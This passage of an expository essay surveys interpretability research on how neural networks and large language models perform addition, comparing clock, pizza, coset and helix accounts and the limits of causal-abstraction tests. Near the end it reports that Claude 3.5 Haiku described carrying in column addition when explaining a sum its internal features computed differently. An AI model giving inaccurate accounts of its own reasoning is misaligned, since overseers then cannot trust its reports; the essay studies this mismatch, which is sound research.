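| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

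The network still has to treat opposite ends of a line as the same answer. Zhong and colleagues give a simple way to do it with absolute values, which ordinary neurons can produce by setting negative inputs to zero. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, never more than about 0.17 away. Taking absolute values removes the difference between the two ends, and the doubling turns the average angle back into the angle of the sum. The score for a candidate answer *c* then comes out as roughly

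|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends only on how far apart *a* and *b* are. The clock handles every pair equally well, but the pizza's signal fades as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the dial. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so the midpoint is the centre of the dial for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, and the two sums can't be told apart from it. With a prime modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. At frequency 17 modulo 59, two numbers that are 26 apart give a signal 0.03 times as strong as two equal numbers. Using several frequencies helps, because for the same pair that ratio is 0.53 at frequency 3.

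To check this account, Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the network's circles at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right and failed on pairs that were certain distances apart, while the standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on distance. With three circles, the fixed-attention network reached 91.4% and the standard one 100%. These would be two algorithms under Marr's advice to look at how methods fail.

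Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with attention ranging from fixed to free. As attention became freer, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, but they think some networks near the boundary are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. If a network uses both algorithms, it is neither simply the same as nor simply different from a network that uses only one.

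Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had clean circles, which further limits the comparison. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. Some of those networks may use the same algorithms in a messier form. The team's measure of a clean circle requires each of the four main directions in the embedding to follow a single frequency, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail it.

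### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one procedure. They name it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is also the basis for the proposal that grid cells identify a rat's position by remainders.

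The exact theorem splits a modular sum into smaller ones. Suppose the task is to add 50 and 60 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 4, which add up to 5. Divided by 13, they leave 11 and 8, which add up to 19, and 19 leaves 6 when divided by 13. The numbers below 91 that leave 6 when divided by 13 are 6, 19, 32, 45, 58, 71 and 84, and only 19 also leaves 5 when divided by 7. The two small sums together therefore identify the answer as 19, which is 110 − 91.

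That method needs a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets. A coset is a set of numbers that have the same remainder, and the numbers in an approximate coset only nearly share one. In the 2023 network, the wave at frequency 14 almost repeats every 8 numbers, so a neuron at that frequency that responds most strongly to 0 also responds strongly to 8, 16, 97 and 105. Neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a different approximate coset, and the right answer is in all of them.

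McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* at the same frequency, and across most training settings they could replace the neurons with such formulas without losing accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When they trained on modulus 66, which is composite, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. This tendency is good evidence for a link with the theorem, since nothing in the clock or pizza formulas makes such frequencies more likely.

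Networks with a single hidden layer that receive the symbols directly, without a learned embedding, fit the procedure less well. They use every frequency up to half the modulus, while the procedure, as McCracken and colleagues state it, uses a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues still count these networks as instances of the procedure, so they are already deciding which details matter.

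They defend the grouping by comparing it with breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of linked points that visits all the neighbours of the starting point, then all their neighbours, and so on. Programmers regard it as one algorithm whether the program keeps the points still to visit in a queue or in a linked list. On this view, the clock and the pizza are like two programs for the same search.

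In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place the shared procedure at Marr's computational level, although they call it an algorithm. It doesn't fit either level neatly. "Adds modulo 59" describes what these networks compute, but a lookup table fits that description too. The approximate theorem is more specific because it describes how partial answers combine, but it doesn't specify whether the network multiplies waves or averages points. The theorem is closest to what Marr called the logic of the strategy.

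This description is general enough to also cover the proposal about grid cells. If the proposal is right, a transformer doing sums and a rat tracking its location would share an algorithm, but a person doing the same sums on paper would not use it. That classification might suit a researcher interested in periodic codes, but it would be of little use for predicting how the rat, the person or the transformer learns and makes mistakes.

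### The disc and the torus

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the previous one, argued more directly against the distinction between clocks and pizzas. They trained several hundred networks to add modulo 59, using four designs that differ in how they combine the two numbers. They then grouped the neurons by frequency and studied the shape of each group's combined activity over all 3,481 pairs of numbers, rather than interpreting neurons one at a time.

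Their starting point is the finding that a first-layer neuron receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Each wave has a phase, an angle that determines which number gives the strongest input. If a neuron uses the same phase φ for both numbers, its input is cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ). The identity for the cosine of a sum turns this into

cos φ (cos *wa* + cos *wb*) − sin φ (sin *wa* + sin *wb*)

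The quantities in brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza's halfway point. However many neurons the group contains, their inputs depend only on those two numbers, and over all pairs the points fill a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the group depends on four numbers, the cosine and sine of *wa* and the cosine and sine of *wb*. These give separate positions on two circles, which together specify a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. One position gives how far round the ring the point lies, and the other gives how far round the tube.

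| Design | How the two numbers reach the neurons | Shape found in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding network | The network adds the two embeddings | Disc |
| Joining network | The network places the embeddings side by side | Torus |
| Transformer with fixed attention, the "pizza" design | Attention gives both equal weight | Mostly disc |
| Transformer with learned attention, the "clock" design | Attention sets the weights | Mostly disc |

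The clock would instead put each pair on a circle in the first layer, at the angle of the sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They also tested a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the input to its neurons at one frequency, and the points formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm.

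Part of this conclusion follows from the assumption that each neuron contains a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Adding the waves does not multiply them, so a theorem about such neurons excludes the clock from the start. The argument therefore depends on the measurements, which support a slightly weaker claim. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in the learned-attention design also contain a wave in *a* + *b*, which the clock would provide. They describe attention there as a weak form of the required multiplication. These findings fit the claim that the clock plays a minor part better than the claim that it does not occur.

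There is a similar gap in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' comparison of the two transformer designs. They measured the distance between two collections of results, which is zero if the collections match. On one of Zhong and colleagues' own tests, which compares how sensitive a score is to each of the two inputs, the distance between the designs was 0.775. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the designs "very close to each other" in their text, but label this difference "very strong" in their table. The other test, of whether the right answer's score depends on *a* − *b*, gave a smaller distance of 0.21. Networks with learned attention were spread over a wide range, and neither test could always distinguish the designs. So Zhong and colleagues' two types look more like regions of a continuum than separate categories, although the designs do differ on average.

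Later work suggests that the torus is also a valid way to compute the sums. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof that a network of ordinary neurons with random, unrelated phases for the two inputs gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc and the torus as one family of representation because the disc is a projection of the torus. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together maps each point of the torus to a point of the disc. But being a projection is a weak relation, since mapping every point of the torus to zero is also a projection, and it destroys all the information. To decide whether the disc and the torus are the same representation, we need to know what information the projection loses.

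In exact terms, taking the midpoint loses very little information. Every point inside a circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord, so the midpoint determines which two numbers were added, though not their order, which does not affect the sum. With a prime modulus, no pair has its midpoint at the centre. A calculator with unlimited precision could therefore recover everything that addition needs from either shape.

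A trained network has limited precision, so small errors can make it confuse pairs of nearly opposite numbers, which crowd together near the centre of the disc. Pairs don't crowd together this way on the torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the joining network's neurons responded about equally strongly to all pairs. In the other three designs, the response was strongest when *a* and *b* were close on the dial. The shapes also differ in their topology, which the method measures. A disc has no holes, while a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed hollow, so neither can be stretched into the other.

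The disc and the torus therefore count as the same representation if the aim is to explain how these networks get the right answers, but as different ones if the aim is to predict which sums will fail first under noise or damage. The old names fit poorly, because the design that treats all pairs alike, as the clock was supposed to, is the joining network, which has no attention.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes idealized networks built from cosine waves, from square waves, and from a mixture of both. A square wave has only two values, so it shows only which half of the dial a number is in. All three versions reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows. Whether they are one algorithm or three depends on whether the shape of the wave is part of the algorithm or a detail of how the network carries it out.

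### Networks that combine shuffles

The clock and pizza accounts describe different networks, but researchers have also given different accounts of networks trained in the same way on a harder task, combining two shuffles. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five cards and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The rearrangements form a group, as the hours on a clock face do under addition.

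Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), proposed that networks learn to represent each operation as a matrix, a grid of numbers that can be multiplied by another grid. The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. The trigonometric algorithm is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found that they used cosets instead. A coset is a set such as all 24 shuffles that move the second card to fourth place. If the first shuffle is in that set, and the second is in the set that moves the fourth card to first place, the combined shuffle must move the second card to first place.

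McCracken and colleagues say this result refutes the matrix account. It also fits their own proposal, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets, but they have not tested the groups between modular addition and shuffles. Wilson Wu and colleagues had already worked towards a single account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024).

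Mathematics gives some reason to expect the two explanations to overlap. A shuffle can be written as a matrix, a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones, with a one in the fourth row of the second column if the second card moves to fourth place. Each entry records whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. Multiplying two such grids performs the coset reasoning about the second and fourth cards for every card at once. Chughtai and colleagues' matrices are more compact, but the grid breaks down into matrices of their type. So part of the disagreement may be about vocabulary. The rest is a factual question about whether a given network computes something like a whole matrix product or checks a few selected cosets.

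### Testing whether a network carries out an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal method for testing whether a network uses a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm with its intermediate quantities, proposes which part of the network holds each quantity, and checks whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 113, and the candidate algorithm adds the first two and then the third. Given 20, 30 and 40, the network answers 90, and the algorithm's subtotal is 50. Given 1, 2 and 3, the subtotal is 3. The researcher copies the activity that supposedly holds the 3 into the first run, replacing the activity that supposedly holds the 50. If the network now answers 43, which is 3 + 40, it has behaved as the algorithm would. The share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is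 called interchange intervention accuracy. An algorithm that added the last two numbers first would give different results for the same swaps, so the test can in principle tell the two algorithms apart.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one algorithm can pass such a test for a given network. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A circuit can compute XOR in several ways. For instance, it can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one location.

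They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the whole task by themselves. They found many such parts and several valid interpretations of each. They kept the goal of the explanation and the method of simplifying fixed, so the competing explanations were not just descriptions of one process at different levels of detail.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few opportunities for two algorithms to behave differently. A network that adds modulo 113 has 12,769, and far more ways to swap activity from one run into another. Using a task with more inputs may well help in practice, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that more inputs alone won't solve the problem.

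The problem is translating between the network's activity and the algorithm's quantities. A quantity need not correspond to any particular neurons, so researchers use a mathematical map to rearrange the activity before they swap anything, and reverse the rearrangement afterwards. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activity inside the network and that some internal state produces each possible output. A sufficiently powerful map can then distinguish the inputs and translate back to whichever internal state produces the answer the algorithm requires. In that case, the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

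They also demonstrated the problem on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave an apple to", where the answer is Anna. An untrained model can't do this, but with a flexible enough map the swaps came out right 100% of the time. Hilary Putnam raised a related worry in 1988, when he argued that almost any ordinary object carries out every finite computation if we interpret its physical states loosely enough.

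Most researchers avoid this result by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and mix the activity but can't multiply parts of it together. That keeps the test meaningful, but it assumes that networks store information in a form that linear maps can read, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks sometimes don't. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. One of their results suggests that complexity could be a matter of degree. As language models went through training, they needed simpler and simpler maps for a perfect match. A match that needs only a simple map therefore seems to be better evidence about a network than one that needs a complex map, even though there is no clear cutoff beyond which a match stops being evidence.

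The choice of map also affects the argument about clocks. On the torus, the four coordinates are the cosine and sine for *a* and for *b*. The cosine and sine of the sum are not linear combinations of these coordinates, but the angle-sum identities give them from products of pairs of coordinates. The first layer therefore doesn't yet represent the sum if only linear maps are allowed, but it does if products are allowed, although finding the sum that way shows little, since the inputs already determine it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rely on linear maps when they say that these first layers contain a disc or a torus and not a clock. That choice is sensible, but a finding about which algorithm the network runs depends on it.

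### Sameness at a level of detail

Pylyshyn used the basic operations of the functional architecture to decide what counts as a step in an algorithm, and therefore how finely to describe it. Researchers know these operations exactly for an artificial network, so his rule ought to work especially well there.

Comparing networks by their basic operations draws distinctions in the wrong places. The basic operations of an ordinary network are weighted sums, setting negative values to zero and, in a transformer, the multiplication done by attention. At that level an algorithm is a list of weights, so two training runs of the same design produce two different algorithms. Even the five networks that Nanda and colleagues compared would each have a different one, because each used its own set of frequencies. Changing the basic operations can also make a whole procedure unnecessary. One of the sine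 neurons that Huang and Li studied can produce the sine of a sum directly, whereas a transformer needs several products or absolute values. They also prove that two sine neurons with an adjustable offset can handle lists of every length, while no network of the ordinary neurons they studied, without attention, can be exact for two different lengths unless the lengths differ by a multiple of the modulus.

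Researchers who work on these networks mostly use a looser rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) use "algorithm" only for the shared wave computation and "circuit" for the way particular neurons carry it out. They changed the training procedure for networks that add modulo 31 and got the same algorithm each time, but in circuits that ranged from about 154 to about 254 effective neurons out of 256. Networks whose circuits were spread over more neurons held up better when neurons were deleted at random. Those with more concentrated circuits later learned subtraction about twice as fast, mainly by using neurons that had been nearly unused. So two networks can share an algorithm in this sense and still respond differently to damage and new training, which are among the things a psychologist would most want to know about a learner.

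The possible descriptions, from coarse to fine, group the systems differently.

| Description of the algorithm | Disc network and torus network | Either network and a person adding on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact that adding the modulus changes nothing | Same | Same |
| Combines several periodic codes, each of which narrows down the answer | Same | Different |
| Places each pair of numbers on a disc, or on a torus | Different | Different |
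| Applies particular weights at particular frequencies | Different, and so are two runs of one design | Different |

There seems to be no fact about whether two networks use the same algorithm until someone fixes the level of detail and the kinds of map that count. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that even then there may not be a single answer, at least for very small networks. Sameness still isn't a matter of taste, because experiments can prove a description wrong once a researcher has fixed it. For example, the discovery of the disc disproved the idea that learned-attention networks put each pair on a circle in the first layer. Some descriptions also support more predictions than others. The difference between disc and torus predicts which sums are fragile, and the coset description predicts which frequencies a network will prefer when the modulus has factors.

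This is a serious gap in the algorithm criterion, because "the same representations and steps" has no definite meaning without a level of description, and Marr's three questions don't supply one. A supporter of the criterion could choose the level at which findings carry over best. But the best level for findings about errors may not be the best for findings about learning, so two systems could share a cognitive kind for one purpose and not for another. The gap matters less when comparing networks with people, because they share an algorithm only under the coarsest description in the table.

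## How large language models add ordinary numbers

The networks compared so far learned only one table of sums. A large language model learns to add while learning to predict text, without its developers building in a method. It must also do ordinary addition, where totals keep growing instead of wrapping round. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three research teams looked inside such models while they added two numbers. One team found numbers stored on a helix, another found a collection of narrow rules, and the third found two parallel paths.

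### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion weights each, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models read a number in this range as a single symbol, so the input doesn't show that 36 is made of a 3 and a 6.

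Kantamneni and Tegmark broke down GPT-J's activity for the numbers 0 to 360 into waves and found strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They also found a part that rises roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They added a wave of period 100 and described each number by nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, in which the position around the circle gives the number's remainder when divided by the period, and the height gives its size.

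Adding 36 and 59 on this helix means adding the angles on each circle, as in the trigonometric algorithm, and adding the heights.

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| Circle of period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Circle of period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Circle of period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |
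| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is about 95 |

In principle, a model could add using the line alone. But 94 and 95 are close together on the line and only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, while they are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10 and opposite each other on the smallest. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use the circles for accuracy, much as people use decimal digits rather than slide rules.

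To test whether GPT-J depends on the helix, they gave it a different sum, replaced its activity for the first number with the fitted helix for the original number, and measured how far the original answer's score rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied over all of the original activity. Using a curve built from powers of the number instead of the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix worked less well for division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so the model may represent numbers with more than the helix.

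In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that it requires. This is a large gap, because a model that stores every number on a helix would presumably store a sum such as 95 there whatever procedure produced it, just as a person writes "95" in decimal whether she counted or remembered. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for the helix representation than for the steps of the algorithm. They acknowledge that the clock may be only one method among several, and the helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, the newest and most accurate of their models.

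### A bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm. They found the neurons that matter by replacing each one's activity with its activity on another problem. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the models to answer correctly.

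The team then plotted how each of these neurons responded to different pairs of numbers, and many followed a simple rule. On the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron was active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. Each rule favoured many answers, but their combined effect was to raise the score of 158 the most. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind.

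Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule cut accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. The problems Llama got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, although the team had expected errors where too few rules applied. Together, though, those neurons pushed less strongly towards the right answer. We can usually point to the step where a person's sum went wrong, but these errors may have no such step.

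The rules also developed differently from the wave mechanism in the 2023 network, which replaced memorized answers. In Pythia, the team found that the rules accumulated gradually from the earliest stage at which the model could add reasonably well, with no sign that they replaced an older mechanism.

Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia, so "one algorithm" and "no algorithm" can both be right only if they are compatible. Some of the disagreement is about the level of detail, as with the clock and the pizza. Adding up the support from many narrow rules is itself a procedure, and the trigonometric algorithm also finishes by adding up scores.

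Later work brings the two accounts closer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers across several tasks. The neurons fall into separate clusters, each computing the sum for a wave of a different period. Neurons that individually seem to follow narrow rules, such as "the sum ends in 5", form a circle when viewed as a cluster.

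### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million units called features, and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They then checked the results by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

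*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the prompt 36 + 59, uses one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to determine its last digit, and that neither path carries the 1 into the tens column.

| Stage | Column addition | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | 3 tens and 6 ones, 5 tens and 9 ones | One number near 36 and one near 60; one ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
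| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 |
| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | The sum is near 92 |
| Answer | Write 9 in front of 5 | 95 fits both |

The estimate can be rough. An estimate of 92 works as well as one of 95, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to anything between 90 and 100. The estimate also takes the place of carrying, because it already reflects the full size of 36 and 59, not only their tens.

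The last-digit path depends on what the team calls a lookup table feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The path needs this intermediate step because a unit that adds up its inputs and responds above a threshold can't detect a total directly. If it responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, since those two pairs together supply the same inputs. A single feature for 6 and 9 covers 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so the table is much smaller than one that stores every answer, and closer to what children memorize at school.

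The two methods should produce different mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85. A bad estimate could also make the model's answer wrong by exactly ten, but the answer could be too high or too low, and this could happen on sums that involve no carrying. A fault in the last-digit path should leave the size about right. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which is about the right size and has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92, so the two paths may not be as separate as the table suggests.

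The same lookup feature works outside arithmetic problems. It is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. It is also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the team swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The finding about one task carried over to others, as findings about members of a kind are supposed to.

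Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. The two paths are therefore a good but simplified account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and the model may not handle every sum the same way.

### Months, digits and carries

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", which amount to adding modulo 12. The model adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It arranges the names of the months in a circle, so it could have solved the questions by rotation, as the 2023 network would. When the team copied the activity from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114.

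A person does 87 + 64 modulo 113 in the same order, adding first and then applying the modulus. Llama's errors also fit this method. It got 82% of the months questions right when the number of months to add was 12 or less, and most of its errors came where the answer had to pass December. Passing December should be harder for a person too, but not for the trigonometric algorithm. So on calendar questions, a model trained on text is more like a person than a network trained only on modular addition is. But Llama did badly when asked explicitly for sums modulo 12, whereas a person who can do the months questions only has to learn that "modulo 12" means the same thing.

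Several studies suggest that models also do something like carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that sums, carries and digits become readable from the activity of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct in an orderly sequence from layer to layer, which seems more like a series of steps than a bag of rules. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that information can be readable from a network's activity without the network using it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a more direct test. As the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replace the activity of the part that produces the tens digit with that part's activity from 347 + 482 = 829. If the part also passed on the carry, the answer would become 628, and if it handled only its own digit, 528. The researchers conclude that the parts for each digit work largely independently and that separate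 mechanisms probably handle carries.

Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 are very common. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them in transformers, in other types of language model and even in older word embeddings, which do no arithmetic. Only some of these systems represented remainders cleanly. Finding the waves in a model is therefore weak evidence that it adds with them. Changing the waves and observing the model's answers, as Feucht and colleagues did, gives much stronger evidence.

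Published studies lag behind the newest models, which may add differently. Feucht and colleagues, for example, studied a model from 2024. Even models from that time differ, since Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must need another method to combine them.

### Asking the model how it did it

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to make 9. The team traced the model's activity when it gave the sum in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The model had described column addition correctly but had not used it.

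Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, most of which mention carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, and nothing in that process linked the two skills. This account implies that the model would have mentioned carrying whatever method it used, so its explanation is not evidence of how it adds.

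The model's report of its method is partly right, since the model does combine a 6 with a 9 to get a number ending in 5. This is one question to one model, so it doesn't prove that models can never report their methods accurately. But such a report needs checking against other evidence before anyone relies on it.

People's reports need checking too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes the information available to whatever produces a report from the processes the report is about, and draws on a case that Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in 1978. Surgeons had separated the two halves of a patient's brain. The half that controls speech saw a chicken claw, and the other half saw a snow scene. The patient's left hand, controlled by the half that had seen the snow, chose a picture of a shovel, and he explained that you need a shovel to clean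 out the chicken shed. Psychologists still use what people say about their arithmetic, but they have independent reasons to trust it. In Siegler's study, when children said they had counted up from the larger number, their times did increase with the size of the smaller one, whereas Haiku's report failed the equivalent check.

### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz think that findings like these call for a different way of asking whether language models understand. They arrange a model's mechanisms in a hierarchy. At the bottom are memorized passages, word statistics and shallow rules. Above them, they distinguish three kinds of understanding:

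- conceptual understanding, when a model connects the many ways of describing one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a single internal feature;
- state-of-the-world understanding, when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes;
- principled understanding, when it replaces a collection of memorized facts with a compact mechanism that links them, as the 2023 network did.

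On their view, each of these resembles human understanding in that it brings scattered cases together and the model uses the result to produce its answers. The difference is that the lower mechanisms remain. A model may apply a principle and a crude rule to the same question at once, and its answer depends on both. One therefore has to ask which mechanisms are responsible for a given task, rather than where language models in general belong in the hierarchy.

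Queloz and Beckmann take this further in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a manuscript that compares a model to a jury that changes every morning. Each new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left, some jurors reason well and others badly, and at the end the jury returns one verdict. Each layer of a language model likewise reads from and adds to a shared record. Several combinations of mechanisms may be enough for a task without any one of them being indispensable. Queloz and Beckmann argue that when a person can explain something, we can infer that she can probably also do it, predict it and correct mistakes about it. That inference is risky with models, as Haiku's account of carrying illustrates on a small scale.

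One could object that human minds contain many mechanisms too, and Queloz and Beckmann mention several theories on which this is true. They reply that in people the relevant abilities go together reliably enough for the inference to work in practice, whether because of how the brain coordinates them or because of outside supports. They base this on common experience, not measurement. Arithmetic gives it mixed support, since many people can carry when adding but can't explain why carrying works.

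People seem to have separate ways of estimating the size of a sum and finding its exact value. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen reported in 1991 on a brain-damaged patient who could no longer do exact sums as simple as 2 + 2, but could tell that 9 was far too large. Haiku may be unusual in that neither of its two paths gives the answer without the other. A person adding on paper gets the whole answer from the exact method, and uses her sense of size, if at all, to check it.

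### Which algorithm decides the kind?

People also use several methods for simple sums, but they mostly use one at a time, so each calculation can be matched to a single algorithm. A language model may use several methods in the same calculation, so the algorithm criterion needs a rule for which one counts.

One answer is that they all do, and that the model belongs to a kind for each. The last-digit path would then put Haiku in a kind with every adult who remembers that 6 and 9 make 15, and the estimate would put it in a kind with a slide rule, which also gives rough answers. Neither classification predicts that Haiku will answer 95, because the last-digit path doesn't rule out 85 or 105 and the estimate doesn't rule out 91 or 93.

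Alternatively, the whole combination of rules could count as one algorithm. This probably describes the model best, since its answer depends on the combination. But then hardly any person shares a cognitive kind with the model, and the model may not even share one with itself across problems, since different problems involve different rules.

The remaining option is to classify the model by the mechanisms that contribute most, but the obvious measures of contribution disagree. Suppose a model has two mechanisms, and either one alone would get a sum right. Removing one changes nothing, which suggests that neither contributes, but keeping only one still gives the right answer, which suggests that each contributes everything. We could give each half the credit, but then no mechanism contributes most. Queloz and Beckmann think that language models are often in roughly this position. Nikankin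 and colleagues' results show a milder version, in which removing one type of rule lowered accuracy by 29 points, while removing 25 well-chosen neurons from each layer brought it close to zero.

Averaging over many sums could provide a workable rule, but sharing an algorithm would then be a matter of degree, which the criterion as usually stated doesn't allow.

### Writing out the carry

Developers now train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and for a long sum the models often write out column addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) analysed 202 such solutions to 101 sums of four-digit and six-digit numbers. The researchers divided the solutions into 5,598 short pieces, some of which add a carry from an earlier column, in phrases such as "plus the carried-over".

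Suppose a model writes that 6 and 9 make 15, that it puts down 5 and carries 1, that 3 and 5 and 1 make 9, and that the answer is 95. Haiku explained its answer in nearly these words, and the explanation was false. Haiku wrote it after the answer, so it could not have helped produce the answer. When a model writes the steps first, it reads them back as it writes each further piece, so they can help it reach the answer, as working on paper helps a pupil. If the answer depends on those steps, they are a true record of how the model got it.

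A researcher can test whether the model's answer depends on its written steps by changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" in its working for 36 + 59 and letting it continue. If the model follows the written steps, it should answer 85. If it has already found the answer by its two internal paths, it might still write 95, in which case the answer doesn't depend on the working. This second outcome is quite possible, because models can do this sum without any working. It is less likely with two six-digit numbers, where written working presumably helps more.

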